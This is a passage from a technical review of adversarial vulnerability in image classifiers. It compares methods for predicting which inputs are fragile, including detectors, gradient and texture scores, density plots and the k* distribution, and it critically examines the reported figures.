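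A deep network can learn a more complex decision boundary than a single threshold. Suppose a network keeps the threshold at 4.5 but also assigns class B to embeddings between 0.1 and 0.2. It still classifies all six points correctly, but the point at 0, which used to be one of the two hardest to flip, now has a minimum perturbation of 0.1 and is the most fragile. The data haven't changed, and a network trained from different random weights would probably not assign class B to that interval.

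Agreement between models is evidence that fragility comes from the data, but it only rules out the factors that differed between those models. Two networks with the same architecture and training images may share a weakness that a third lacks. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a way to isolate the effect of the random weights, using two surrogates (stand-ins for a model the attacker can't inspect) that differ only in those weights. It crafts 10,000 matching adversarial examples on each surrogate, tries them on 100 target models, and measures how often matching examples have the same outcome. This rate can be high by chance. If each example fools a target 10% of the time, independently of its match, the outcomes still agree 82% of the time. A rank correlation between two models' minimum perturbations avoids this problem because it is near zero when the rankings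 are unrelated.

### A detector that reads other models' embeddings

Raina and Gales start with three networks they can inspect: a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. For each network and image, they find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. An image is *attackable* for a network if this perturbation's size is below 0.05 and *robust* if it is above 0.39. An image is *universally* attackable or robust if it has that label for every network considered.

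Raina and Gales then train a small detector with one hidden layer for each network. It takes the network's embedding of the unaltered image and outputs the probability that the image is attackable. Other detectors do the same for robust images. To score a new image, they pass it through the three encoders and average the three probabilities, which requires no attack and no access to the target. They also raise the average to a power, because the more networks there are, the fewer images are attackable on all of them. This doesn't change how the images rank.

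Raina and Gales trained the detectors on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and, separately, on 10,000 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They tested them on 10,000 new images from each dataset and a fourth network, a Wide ResNet, that they had not used in training. For comparison, they also flagged images by confidence alone, using either the Wide ResNet's confidence or the combined confidence of the three known networks. The F1 score below combines precision (the share of flagged images that have the label) with recall (the share of labelled images that the method flags), at the threshold that gives the best result.

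| Images to find | Dataset | Target's confidence | Known networks' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable for the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable for all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust for the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
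| Robust for all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detector's advantage over confidence is therefore narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. It beats confidence throughout on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it does so only for images that have the same label for all four networks. For one particular target on CIFAR-10, that target's confidence works slightly better.

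F1 scores are hard to interpret without a base rate. If a share $p$ of the images has the label, flagging every image scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.667 when half of them have it. The scores for attackable images could be close to this baseline. No method scores below the baseline at its best threshold, so the lowest score in each row gives an upper limit on $p$. The lowest score in the last row is 0.026, so at most 1.3% of the images are robust for all four networks. An F1 of 0.565 for finding these images is far better than flagging every image, which would score at most 0.026.

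The same arithmetic gives some evidence about agreement. Raina and Gales also looked for images that were attackable for the Wide ResNet and for none of the other three networks. The lowest F1 scores were 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100, so these images make up at most about 0.3% and 0.9% of the test sets. At a threshold of 0.05, then, almost no image is fragile for the new network alone. (The paper's rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 compare different attacks on the same network, so they aren't evidence of agreement between networks.)

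Raina and Gales repeated the test with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10 and with labels from PGD (projected gradient descent), a stronger attack that takes many small steps. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.233 for universally robust images, while confidence scored at most 0.006. By the calculation above, fewer than 30 of the 10,000 images had this label, so the gap is based on very few cases. On CIFAR-10, the known networks' confidence scored 0.291 for finding images robust for the target, about twice the detector's 0.146.

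### Gradients, surrogates and texture

One backward pass through a network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, use the share of those gradients that are zero after clipping, the *zero gradient percentage* or ZGP:

$$\mathrm{ZGP}(x) = \frac{1}{D}\,\#\{\,i : |\partial \ell/\partial x_i| < t\,\}.$$

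Here $D$ is the number of input coordinates, $\ell$ is the loss and $t$ is a small threshold. A low percentage marks a vulnerable input. The reason is clearest for an $L_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, where an attacker can raise the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial \ell/\partial x_i|$, and coordinates with zero gradient add nothing to the sum.

Computing ZGP requires a stand-in model's gradients but not the target's, and Karunanayake and colleagues report that the measure transfers between architectures. Inputs with the lowest ZGP were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones. When attacking a hidden model, an attack that first filtered its inputs by ZGP outperformed a conventional stand-in-based attack by 44.9% and a conventional query-based attack by 30.4%.

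ZGP doesn't account for the size of the remaining gradients or the margin. It may also partly measure the model's confidence. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, all the gradients shrink as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1, so a very confident prediction will have many gradients below any fixed threshold.

*Expected transferability*, which Levy and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates how likely an existing adversarial example is to work on an unknown model by testing it on several surrogates. In the simplest version, an example that fools seven surrogates out of ten scores 0.7. The analyst doesn't need access to the target. The method still requires an attack to create each example, and it ranks altered inputs instead of original ones, but an attacker could use it to choose which of many candidates to send.

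Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, dispense with the classifier. Their measure, object texture intensity, looks only at the image:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{object}(x) \odot (s * x)\,\big\|_1 .$$

The Sobel filter $s$ responds to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The mask $\mathrm{object}(x)$ is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, and $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the number of colour channels, the height and the width. A small or smooth object gives a low score, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of fragility. This fits with Han and colleagues' finding that the images most sensitive to noise had muted colours and objects that blended into the background. The score is not always model-free, however, because it needs a mask. For ImageNet, the mask came from a trained network that picks out the most prominent object, and for medical images of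 polyps, it came from outlines drawn by hand.

Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by OTI, attacked them on one network and tested the altered images on eight others. The attacks' success rate was on average 13.39% higher among the 10% of images with the lowest OTI than among randomly chosen images. The gain was 12.24% against networks trained to resist attack, and 6.79% when the attack had to produce a specific wrong class. OTI also identified vulnerable images better than object size or texture alone.

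Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target gets the image wrong afterwards, even if it already got that image wrong before the attack. They also argue that small, weakly textured objects are hard to classify, so ordinary errors may account for part of the gain. They ran each experiment once and didn't compare OTI with ZGP or with Raina and Gales's detector.

### Ranking test inputs by ambiguity and atypicality

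In a related problem, software testers have thousands of unlabelled inputs but can label only some, so they want to start with the ones the model gets wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, rank the inputs with a method called DuFP, which needs the labelled training set and the model's embeddings from the layer before the output.

DuFP estimates how densely each class's training points surround the new embedding $z$, from the distance to nearby members of that class. With $p(z \mid j)$ as the density for class $j$, $\hat y$ as the predicted class and $j^*$ as its strongest rival, it computes two scores:

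$$s_{\text{amb}}(z) = \frac{P(j^* \mid z)}{P(\hat y \mid z)}, \qquad s_{\text{atyp}}(z) = \frac{1}{p(z \mid \hat y)}.$$

The ambiguity score is high if the rival is nearly as probable as the predicted class, or more probable. The atypicality score is high if few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby, even when no rival is close. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and ranks the inputs by a weighted average of the two results.

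Let $q_j(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to a nearby member of class $j$. If the classes are equally large, then after the logarithm and rescaling, atypicality depends only on $q_{\hat y}$ and ambiguity only on the ratio $q_{\hat y}/q_{j^*}$. The table gives these values for the six points and for a new input at 12, which the head assigns to class B. Each distance is to the nearest member of the class other than the point itself.

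| Embedding | $q_{\hat y}$ (atypicality) | $q_{j^*}$ | Ratio (ambiguity) | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0 and 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 12 (new) | 3 | 8 | 0.375 | 7.5 |

Ambiguity ranks the original points in the same order as the minimum perturbation does. The new input is as atypical as the points at 4 and 5 but harder to flip than any of the others. A tester has good reason to check it, because the training data contains nothing like it and the model may well be wrong. But DuFP predicts errors, rather than how easily an input can be flipped.

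Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. They scored each method by how early the misclassified inputs appeared in its ranking. A random order scores about 50, and a perfect order scores about 75 if the model gets half of the inputs wrong. Compared with 22 other methods, DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it scored only slightly higher than ranking by the model's confidence alone, 78.8 to 77.1. On the adversarial version, which mixed natural and attacked images in equal parts, DuFP scored 55.6, while confidence scored 49.6, no better than a random order. No method scored above 56.4 in that setting.

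### Which class a point is likely to flip to

An older method works with whole classes. In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) assumed that an attack usually pushes an input into a neighbouring class, and looked for the classes that attract the most such inputs. They compared four distances between classes. Three use the classes' centres: the Euclidean distance, the same distance weighted by the angle between the centres, and the distance on a two-dimensional map of the data. The fourth, *hopping distance*, predicted the outcomes of attacks best. It links every data point to its nearest neighbours and counts how many links it takes to get from a point to the other class.

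Pan and colleagues then draw a map that connects any two classes closer than the *forbidden distance*, beyond which they expect attacks to fail. They give each connected target class a probability that falls with distance, sum these over all source classes, and list the $k$ targets with the highest totals.

With four of the ten classes on the list, the method's accuracy under FGSM was 99.9% and 94.4% for two CIFAR-10 networks, about 64% for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 55.3% for MNIST (handwritten digits). Four classes picked at random would cover 40% of the flips if the flips were spread evenly, so the MNIST result is a modest improvement. Pan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the clean separation of the digit classes, which leaves nearly every class a plausible target. The distances may not fully explain the high CIFAR-10 figures. A large one-step perturbation can push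 most images into the same few classes, and a short list that contains those classes would then score well.

The map could complement a fragility ranking by suggesting where a perturbation will move a fragile point, but it gives every point in a class the same score.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

All of these predictors rely on patterns that hold across many inputs or several models. The pocket near the point at 0 followed no such pattern, and real networks appear to have many similar weaknesses.

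Ilyas and colleagues theorize that adversarial examples exploit *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks trained on the same data learn the same patterns, so an example that exploits them should fool other networks too. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples don't exploit these features. They call these examples *adversarial bugs* and attribute them to flaws specific to one network's weights.

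To tell the two apart, Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and average their outputs. They measure how far the perturbation moves this average and divide by the typical gap between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the copies also respond as if the class had changed, while a result near 0 indicates a bug.

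Two checks support the measure. In the first, Crawford and colleagues made one set of adversarial examples in the ordinary way and another designed not to fool the copies, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. Of the ordinary examples, 95.1% kept the attacker's class. Of the non-transferring examples, 85.7% went back to their original class, as one would expect if they sat in narrow pockets. In the second check, they trained new networks on each kind of example, labelled with the attacker's randomly chosen class. The network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 62.0% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. The network trained on non-transferring examples classified 11.3% correctly, about the level of guessing.

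The mix depends heavily on the budget. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1 on the measure, meaning they are bugs or close to it. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

| $L_\infty$ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
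| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These figures probably understate how often a bug is the nearest weakness. The attack searches for the highest loss within the whole budget, so an image it flips through a non-robust feature at 8/255 may also have a bug within 1/255.

The minimum perturbation is therefore the smaller of two distances, one to the nearest bug and one to the nearest change in a feature that other networks share. For the point at 0 in the network with the pocket, these distances are 0.1 and 4.5. One distance can change without the other. Sharpness-aware minimization removed more than half of the bugs at 1/255, but the average $L_\infty$ perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.013. Training on adversarial examples raised that average to 0.051.

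A single ranking mixes these distances. Bugs are most common at the smallest budgets, so they probably matter most among the points ranked most fragile. Retraining the network with a new seed could then change the top of the list, even with the same data and method. Crawford and colleagues didn't test this on rankings, but it would help explain why Raina and Gales found so few images that were fragile for only one network. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, their threshold of 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the budget at which bugs nearly disappear from the table. Their networks might agree much less at 1/255.

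The right distance for ranking points depends on the threat. An attacker who can inspect the deployed network can exploit weaknesses unique to it as easily as shared ones, so the ordinary minimum perturbation on that network is the right measure. For an attacker who has only a surrogate, or for someone looking for odd images in a dataset, the smallest perturbation that also changes the predictions of retrained copies is more informative. OTI and detectors trained on other networks can predict only this shared fragility, because neither the image nor another network's embedding contains information about a weakness that arose from one random seed.

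## Density plots and measures of class overlap in the embedding

DuFP uses the density of each class to compute two scores for each input. A density plot shows that density across the embedding, so an analyst can see where two classes come close together and which points lie between them. It requires only embeddings and labels, not attacks or gradients. The plot shows where the clean data lie, but not the head's decision boundary or how far a change to the input moves the embedding.

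### Kernel density estimation

A *kernel density estimate* (KDE) places a small bump, the kernel, on every data point and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, the density of a class $c$ that has $n_c$ embeddings $z_i$ with $D$ coordinates each is

$$p_c(z) = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}h^D}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - z_i\|_2^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The *bandwidth* $h$ sets the width of the bumps. A small $h$ gives a spiky density that follows single points, and a large $h$ blurs separate groups together. (Gaussian kernels can also smooth worst-case class distributions, and Gaussian mixtures can support robustness certificates, but a density plot only describes the data.)

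To make the plot, the analyst runs the dataset through the encoder, records the embeddings at a chosen layer and reduces them to two dimensions. The analyst then estimates one density per class, draws its contour lines and looks for points where two classes have similar densities. A ratio does this more reliably than the eye. For a point with label $y$, it is

$$R(z) = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} p_j(z)}{p_y(z)}.$$

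If the classes are equally common, this is DuFP's ambiguity score with the true label in place of the predicted one. A value above 1 means another class is denser at the point's location than the point's own class.

The *overlap coefficient* gives one number for a pair of classes:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\{p_A(z),\, p_B(z)\}\,dz.$$

The overlap coefficient $\mathrm{OVL}$ is 0 if the densities share no region and 1 if they are identical. If the classes are equally common and the densities are correct, a classifier that always picks the class with the higher density at a point has an error rate of $\mathrm{OVL}/2$.

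### The overlap of the six points

In the six-point example, class B (5, 8, 9) is the mirror image of class A (0, 1, 4) about 4.5. Below 4.5, every point of class A is closer than its mirror image, so class A is denser there, and class B is denser above. The overlap is therefore twice the area of class A's density above 4.5. A bump centred at $a$ has a share $\Phi(-(4.5-a)/h)$ of its area there, and each bump counts for a third of the class, so

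$$\mathrm{OVL} = \tfrac{2}{3}\left[\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{4.5}{h}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{3.5}{h}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{0.5}{h}\right)\right].$$

For bandwidths of 0.5 and 2 this gives

$$h = 0.5:\quad \tfrac{2}{3}\,[\Phi(-9) + \Phi(-7) + \Phi(-1)] \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,(0 + 0 + 0.1587) = 0.106,$$

$$h = 2:\quad \tfrac{2}{3}\,[\Phi(-2.25) + \Phi(-1.75) + \Phi(-0.25)] \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,(0.0122 + 0.0401 + 0.4013) = 0.302.$$

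The same six points overlap almost three times as much at the larger bandwidth. The formula tends to 0 as $h$ shrinks and to 1 as it grows, so some bandwidth will produce any overlap in between, and an overlap coefficient means little without its bandwidth. A common rule of thumb sets $h$ to $1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the class and $n$ its size. Here that gives a bandwidth of 1.77 and an overlap of 0.279, but the rule assumes that each class is roughly Gaussian, and three points are too few to check that. Using the same bandwidth for two encoders doesn't make their overlaps comparable if one produces embeddings on a larger scale.

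Computing the ratio $R$ requires a similar sum at each point. For the point at 4 with $h = 2$, and without the constant that both classes share, class A contributes $e^{-2} + e^{-1.125} + 1 = 1.460$ and class B contributes $e^{-0.125} + e^{-2} + e^{-3.125} = 1.062$. The ratio is $1.062/1.460 = 0.73$.

| Embedding | $R$, $h = 0.5$ | $R$, $h = 2$ | $R$, $h = 2$, without the point's own bump | Minimum perturbation |
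|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 2.31 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 8 | $1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.062 | 0.114 | 3.5 |
| 0 and 9 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.022 | 0.044 | 4.5 |

At both bandwidths, the ratio ranks the points in the same order as the minimum perturbation does. But most of class A's density at 4 comes from the bump on the point at 4 itself. Without that bump, the ratio rises to 2.31 at $h = 2$ and to about nine million at $h = 0.5$, so the other five points suggest that an input at 4 belongs to class B. An analyst who scores the same points used to estimate the density should leave out each point's own bump when scoring it.

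### Why KDE fails in hundreds of dimensions

KDE gives almost no useful information in embeddings with hundreds of coordinates, which are common. For example, if embeddings have 512 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, two points typically lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ apart, and the distance rarely differs from that by more than 2 or 3. With $h = 1$, a point 32 away contributes about $10^{-222}$ of a bump's peak, while a point 31 away contributes nearly fifty trillion times as much, so the sum depends almost entirely on the nearest point. With $h = 32$, a point 31 away contributes 0.63 of the peak and a point 33 away contributes 0.59, so the density is nearly flat.

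A better bandwidth can't make up for the shortage of data. For a smooth density and the best choice of $h$, the mean squared error of a KDE falls in proportion to $n^{-4/(D+4)}$. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many points in one dimension, 2.8 times as many in two, and $2^{129}$ times as many in 512. Real embeddings usually vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so these figures are too pessimistic, but the KDE formula does not include this lower dimensionality.

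Counting points directly has the same problem. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the sample density at an embedding as the number of training points in a small neighbourhood divided by the neighbourhood's volume. If the neighbourhood is a ball in 512 dimensions, doubling its radius multiplies its volume by $2^{512}$, and a slightly smaller ball may hold no other points. The paper instead uses the region between two contours of the training loss and assumes that density is roughly constant along each contour. This makes the calculation manageable, but it assigns roughly the same density to all points with the same label and the same loss.

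### What a two-dimensional picture keeps

Most analysts therefore reduce the embedding to two dimensions before they estimate any density, and the picture depends on how they do it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and drops the rest. This can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so a gap between classes in a PCA plot is also a gap in the embedding. But classes that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the embedding. Suppose two classes have means that differ by 1 along one coordinate, where each has a standard deviation of 0.05, and have the same distribution along two other coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps the two coordinates with the larger spread, so the classes overlap, though a threshold on the dropped coordinate would separate them.

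t-SNE tries to keep each point's neighbours. It turns the distances in the embedding into probabilities that one point would choose another as its neighbour, then moves the points around the plane until the probabilities there match as closely as possible. It gives every point its own bandwidth, chosen so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. This evens out differences in density, so a KDE drawn on a t-SNE plot mostly describes the layout that t-SNE produced. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones stay close, and it also rescales distances around each point. The size of a cluster and the width of a gap mean little in either kind of plot, and both methods can break one continuous group into islands.

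In *k\* Distribution*, for example, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) took the final-layer outputs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 1,280 photographs in 16 broad classes and plotted the same vectors in four ways. t-SNE and UMAP showed tight clusters, while PCA and Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along chains of neighbours, showed overlapping classes.

For a linear head with two classes, projecting each point onto the direction perpendicular to the boundary gives its signed distance from that boundary, which is all that matters for its fragility in the embedding. The six-point example is a plot of this kind. But each pair of classes needs its own plot, so ten classes need 45.

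### The k* distribution

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas work with neighbours in the full embedding instead of projecting it. They rank a point's neighbours from nearest to farthest, and the point's $k^*$ is the rank of the first neighbour from another class. They divide $k^*$ by the number of points in the point's own class, so that it is at most 1, and call the values for all points in a class its *$k^*$ distribution*.

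In the six-point example, the nearest neighbour of the point at 4 is the point at 5, so its $k^*$ is 1. The points at 0 and 1 each have two neighbours from class A before the first from class B, so their $k^*$ is 3. Dividing by 3 gives values of 1, 1 and 1/3 for class A. The fragile point has the lowest value, but the other two have the same value even though they are at different positions. Scaling every embedding up by a factor of a thousand would not change the measure, and Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge that it discards absolute distances.

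They classify each class by the skewness of its distribution:

$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (k_i^* - \mu)^3}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (k_i^* - \mu)^2\right)^{3/2}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. Below −0.5, most values are high and the class is *clustered*. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is *overlapped*. Above 0.5, most values are low and the class is *fractured*, which Kotyan and colleagues take to mean that it has split into several groups with other classes between them. Class A in the example has a skewness of −0.71, so it counts as clustered even though one of its three points sits right beside the boundary.

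A network can classify a fractured class accurately. ResNet-50 fractured the bicycles among the 1,280 photographs but still classified 97.5% of them correctly. Whether a class is fractured also depends on the layer. Of the thousand ImageNet classes, 837 were fractured at the network's average-pooling layer and 935 at its final layer.

The method can label classes "fractured" when they overlap completely. If two equally large classes were thoroughly mixed, each neighbour would have an even chance of coming from either. Half the points would have a $k^*$ of 1, a quarter would have 2, and so on. The skewness of $k^*$ would then be about 2.1, and the method would call both classes fractured.

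### Adversarial training makes the clusters look worse

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, is a standard way to increase minimum perturbations. Kotyan and colleagues compared networks trained with and without it on ImageNet and found that the adversarially trained networks produced less tidy clusters. This suggests that visible separation between classes is not a sign of robustness.

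| Network | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Fractured | Overlapped | Clustered | Mean $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.2% | 935 | 56 | 9 | 0.12 |
| | Adversarial | 65.3% | 975 | 20 | 5 | 0.07 |
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 81.4% | 650 | 135 | 215 | 0.26 |
| | Adversarial | 69.2% | 895 | 66 | 39 | 0.11 |
| ViT-B | Standard | 75.5% | 652 | 149 | 199 | 0.26 |
| | Adversarial | 72.9% | 823 | 83 | 94 | 0.15 |

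In all three pairs, the adversarially trained network has more fractured classes and fewer clustered ones. These counts depend on the skewness, and there seems to be a small error in how Kotyan and colleagues calculated it. Each class has 50 images, and by their formula the skewness of 50 values can't exceed $48/7 \approx 6.86$, yet some of their averages reach 7.00. The mean $k^*$ doesn't depend on the skewness and also falls in every pair, so the direction of the result looks sound.

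One explanation is that a network can separate classes by reacting strongly to small details of the input. This produces clear clusters, but it also lets an attacker move an embedding far with a small change to the input. Adversarial training discourages this sensitivity. An embedding closer to the boundary can still be harder to flip if the encoder's Lipschitz constant $L$ has fallen by a larger factor than the distance $d$, because the bound $d/L$ is then larger. Neither a scatter plot nor $k^*$ gives any information about $L$.

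The lower accuracy on clean images could also account for much of the fracturing, because Kotyan and colleagues found that less accurate networks generally have a lower mean $k^*$. Consistent with this, Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024) found in a follow-up, *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, that models on the RobustBench leaderboard with higher accuracy under attack were less fractured. These models also tended to be more accurate on clean images, so the comparison can't separate the two influences. Nearly all of the leaderboard models had some form of robust training, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that robust models are more fractured than standard ones.

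The follow-up is unclear on which kind of robust training fractures classes most. According to its text, models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks have the fewest fractured classes, followed by those trained against $L_2$ attacks and then those trained against ordinary image corruptions. Its table for CIFAR-10 shows the reverse order, with averages of 8.55, 5.63 and 4.05 fractured classes out of ten, respectively. The average skewness in the same table is consistent with the text.

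### Are points in sparse regions more fragile?

In their survey, Xiong and colleagues report that adversarial examples are common in regions with few data points, and that models tend to be more robust when each class is dense. They find this intuitive, since a sparse region gives the model too few samples to learn from. They also report that most of the studies they reviewed looked at one property at a time. Sparse regions often lie between classes, so it's hard to know whether the sparsity or the position between classes matters.

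An example by Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, suggests that the density along the boundary is what counts. Their data have two features and two equally common classes. The features have means of 1 and 0.25 in one class, −1 and −0.25 in the other, and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The boundary that makes the fewest errors on clean data weights the features equally. Goibert and Dohmatob drew a KDE of the data and compared this boundary with one that weights the first feature four times as heavily and passes through sparser regions. Their formula for accuracy under an $L_\infty$ attack gives:

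| Budget | Equal weights | Weights of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 66.8% |

The second boundary is slightly worse on clean data but better under attack, because fewer points lie close to it. For a small budget $\epsilon$, the share of correctly classified points that an attacker can flip is about $\epsilon$ times the density of points at the boundary. Putting the boundary in a sparse region therefore helps, but points in sparse regions are not necessarily fragile.

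In the six-point example with $h = 2$, class A's density is 0.097 at 4, 0.147 at 1 and 0.134 at 0. The point at 0 lies in a sparser spot than the point at 1 but is harder to flip. The same is true of the input at 12 from the DuFP example, where class B's density is only 0.031.

High density doesn't protect a point either. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) studies classifiers that take a vote among the $k$ nearest training points. It proves that in regions where inputs can have either label, the robustness of such a classifier approaches zero as the training data grows without limit, if $k$ stays fixed. As the training points become denser, any neighbourhood of an input, however small, comes to contain spots where most of the $k$ nearest points have the other label, and an attacker can move the input to one of those spots. The ratio between class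 densities is therefore a better guide to finding fragile points than density alone.

Density in an embedding also depends on how the network was trained. As *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* points out, the training loss is the only signal that moves the embeddings. A different loss can pack the same images more tightly or spread them out, so a difference in density between two networks may not come from the data.

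### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture them as lying on or near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A perturbation can move an input along this surface or away from it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) call these on-manifold and off-manifold attacks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. An on-manifold attack has to change what the image shows, such as by turning a 5 into something like a 3, while an off-manifold attack might disturb only the background pixels, so that a person still sees a 5.

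The model has no data away from the manifold, so its boundary there is an extrapolation that can pass very close to the data. For example, suppose each input in the six-point example now has two coordinates, $u$ and $t$, and the encoder computes $z = 0.56u + 1.92t$. Its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{0.56^2 + 1.92^2} = 2$, as before. The clean data all have $t = 0$. An attacker who changes only $u$ must move the input by $0.5/0.56 \approx 0.89$ to flip the point at 4. Changing only $t$ takes $0.5/1.92 \approx 0.26$, and the best combination takes 0.25.

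A plot of the clean data can't show any of this. If the encoder ignored $t$, the six inputs and their embeddings would be the same, and so would every density, overlap coefficient and $k^*$ computed from them, but the minimum input perturbation of the point at 4 would be 0.89 instead of 0.25.

Haldar and colleagues estimate that real data vary locally in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but three methods give estimates of between 13 and 38 local directions of variation. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates and an estimated 9 to 32 such directions.

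Haldar and colleagues then analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to convergence on clean data. Each hidden unit's weights become a weighted sum of training inputs. If the clusters in the data are slightly offset in directions that carry no signal, the weights pick up those offsets. On clean data, the extra weights only add a constant to each unit, so they don't reduce accuracy, but an attacker can change the output by moving the input in those directions. They prove that, with high probability, an off-manifold perturbation exists that flips the prediction, and that the $L_\infty$ size it needs shrinks towards zero as the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows. Its $L_2$ size also shrinks, but levels off.

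Their experiments agree with the theory. Adding a grey border three pixels wide to MNIST images raises the number of coordinates from 784 to 1,156 without adding any information, and networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to attack. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. The estimated number of local directions barely changed and the networks reached about 99% accuracy at each resolution, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to $L_\infty$ attacks. These results concern the input, and the encoder determines how much of an off-manifold change shows up as an unusual embedding. In the example with $u$ and $t$, none of it does, because the attack moves the embedding to just past 4.5, where an ordinary input could also land.

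*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) describes adversarial regions as improbable and close to the data manifold but not on it, and argues that density can fail to distinguish them from regions of normal data. Attacked inputs don't always have a low measured density. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022) drew a sphere around each training image that reached as far as its fifth-nearest neighbour. To measure density, they counted the spheres that contained each new image, averaged the counts, and divided by five. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, the density was 0.83 for clean images. It rose as high as 4.56 under FGSM and to 10.12 under a boundary attack, which starts from an image of another class and moves it towards the original. On MNIST, however, the boundary attack lowered the density from about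 1 to between 0.11 and 0.22.

Venkatesh and Steinbach attribute the increase under FGSM to attacked images gathering in a small region. The measure may also contribute, because isolated training images have large spheres, and an altered image near the middle of the data can fall inside many of them. These results don't show how often a barely visible attack would move an embedding into a denser region, because they are for raw pixels and some of the FGSM changes were visible.

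Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 to flag attacked inputs by their low density in a network's last hidden layer. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found such detectors unreliable against an attacker who knows about them.

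## Least favourable distributions and the samples that carry them

A density plot describes only the clean data. *Least favourable distributions* (LFDs) are the class distributions after an opponent has shifted them, within a limit, to make them as hard to tell apart as possible. They can help to find fragile points because the limit prevents the opponent from moving everything, so the opponent has to choose what to move.

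### Huber's contaminated classes

The idea goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1965 studied how to decide which of two distributions an observation came from when nobody knows either one exactly. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, describe his solution. The opponent may replace a fraction $\epsilon_k$ of class $k$'s density $p_k$ with any other distribution $f$:

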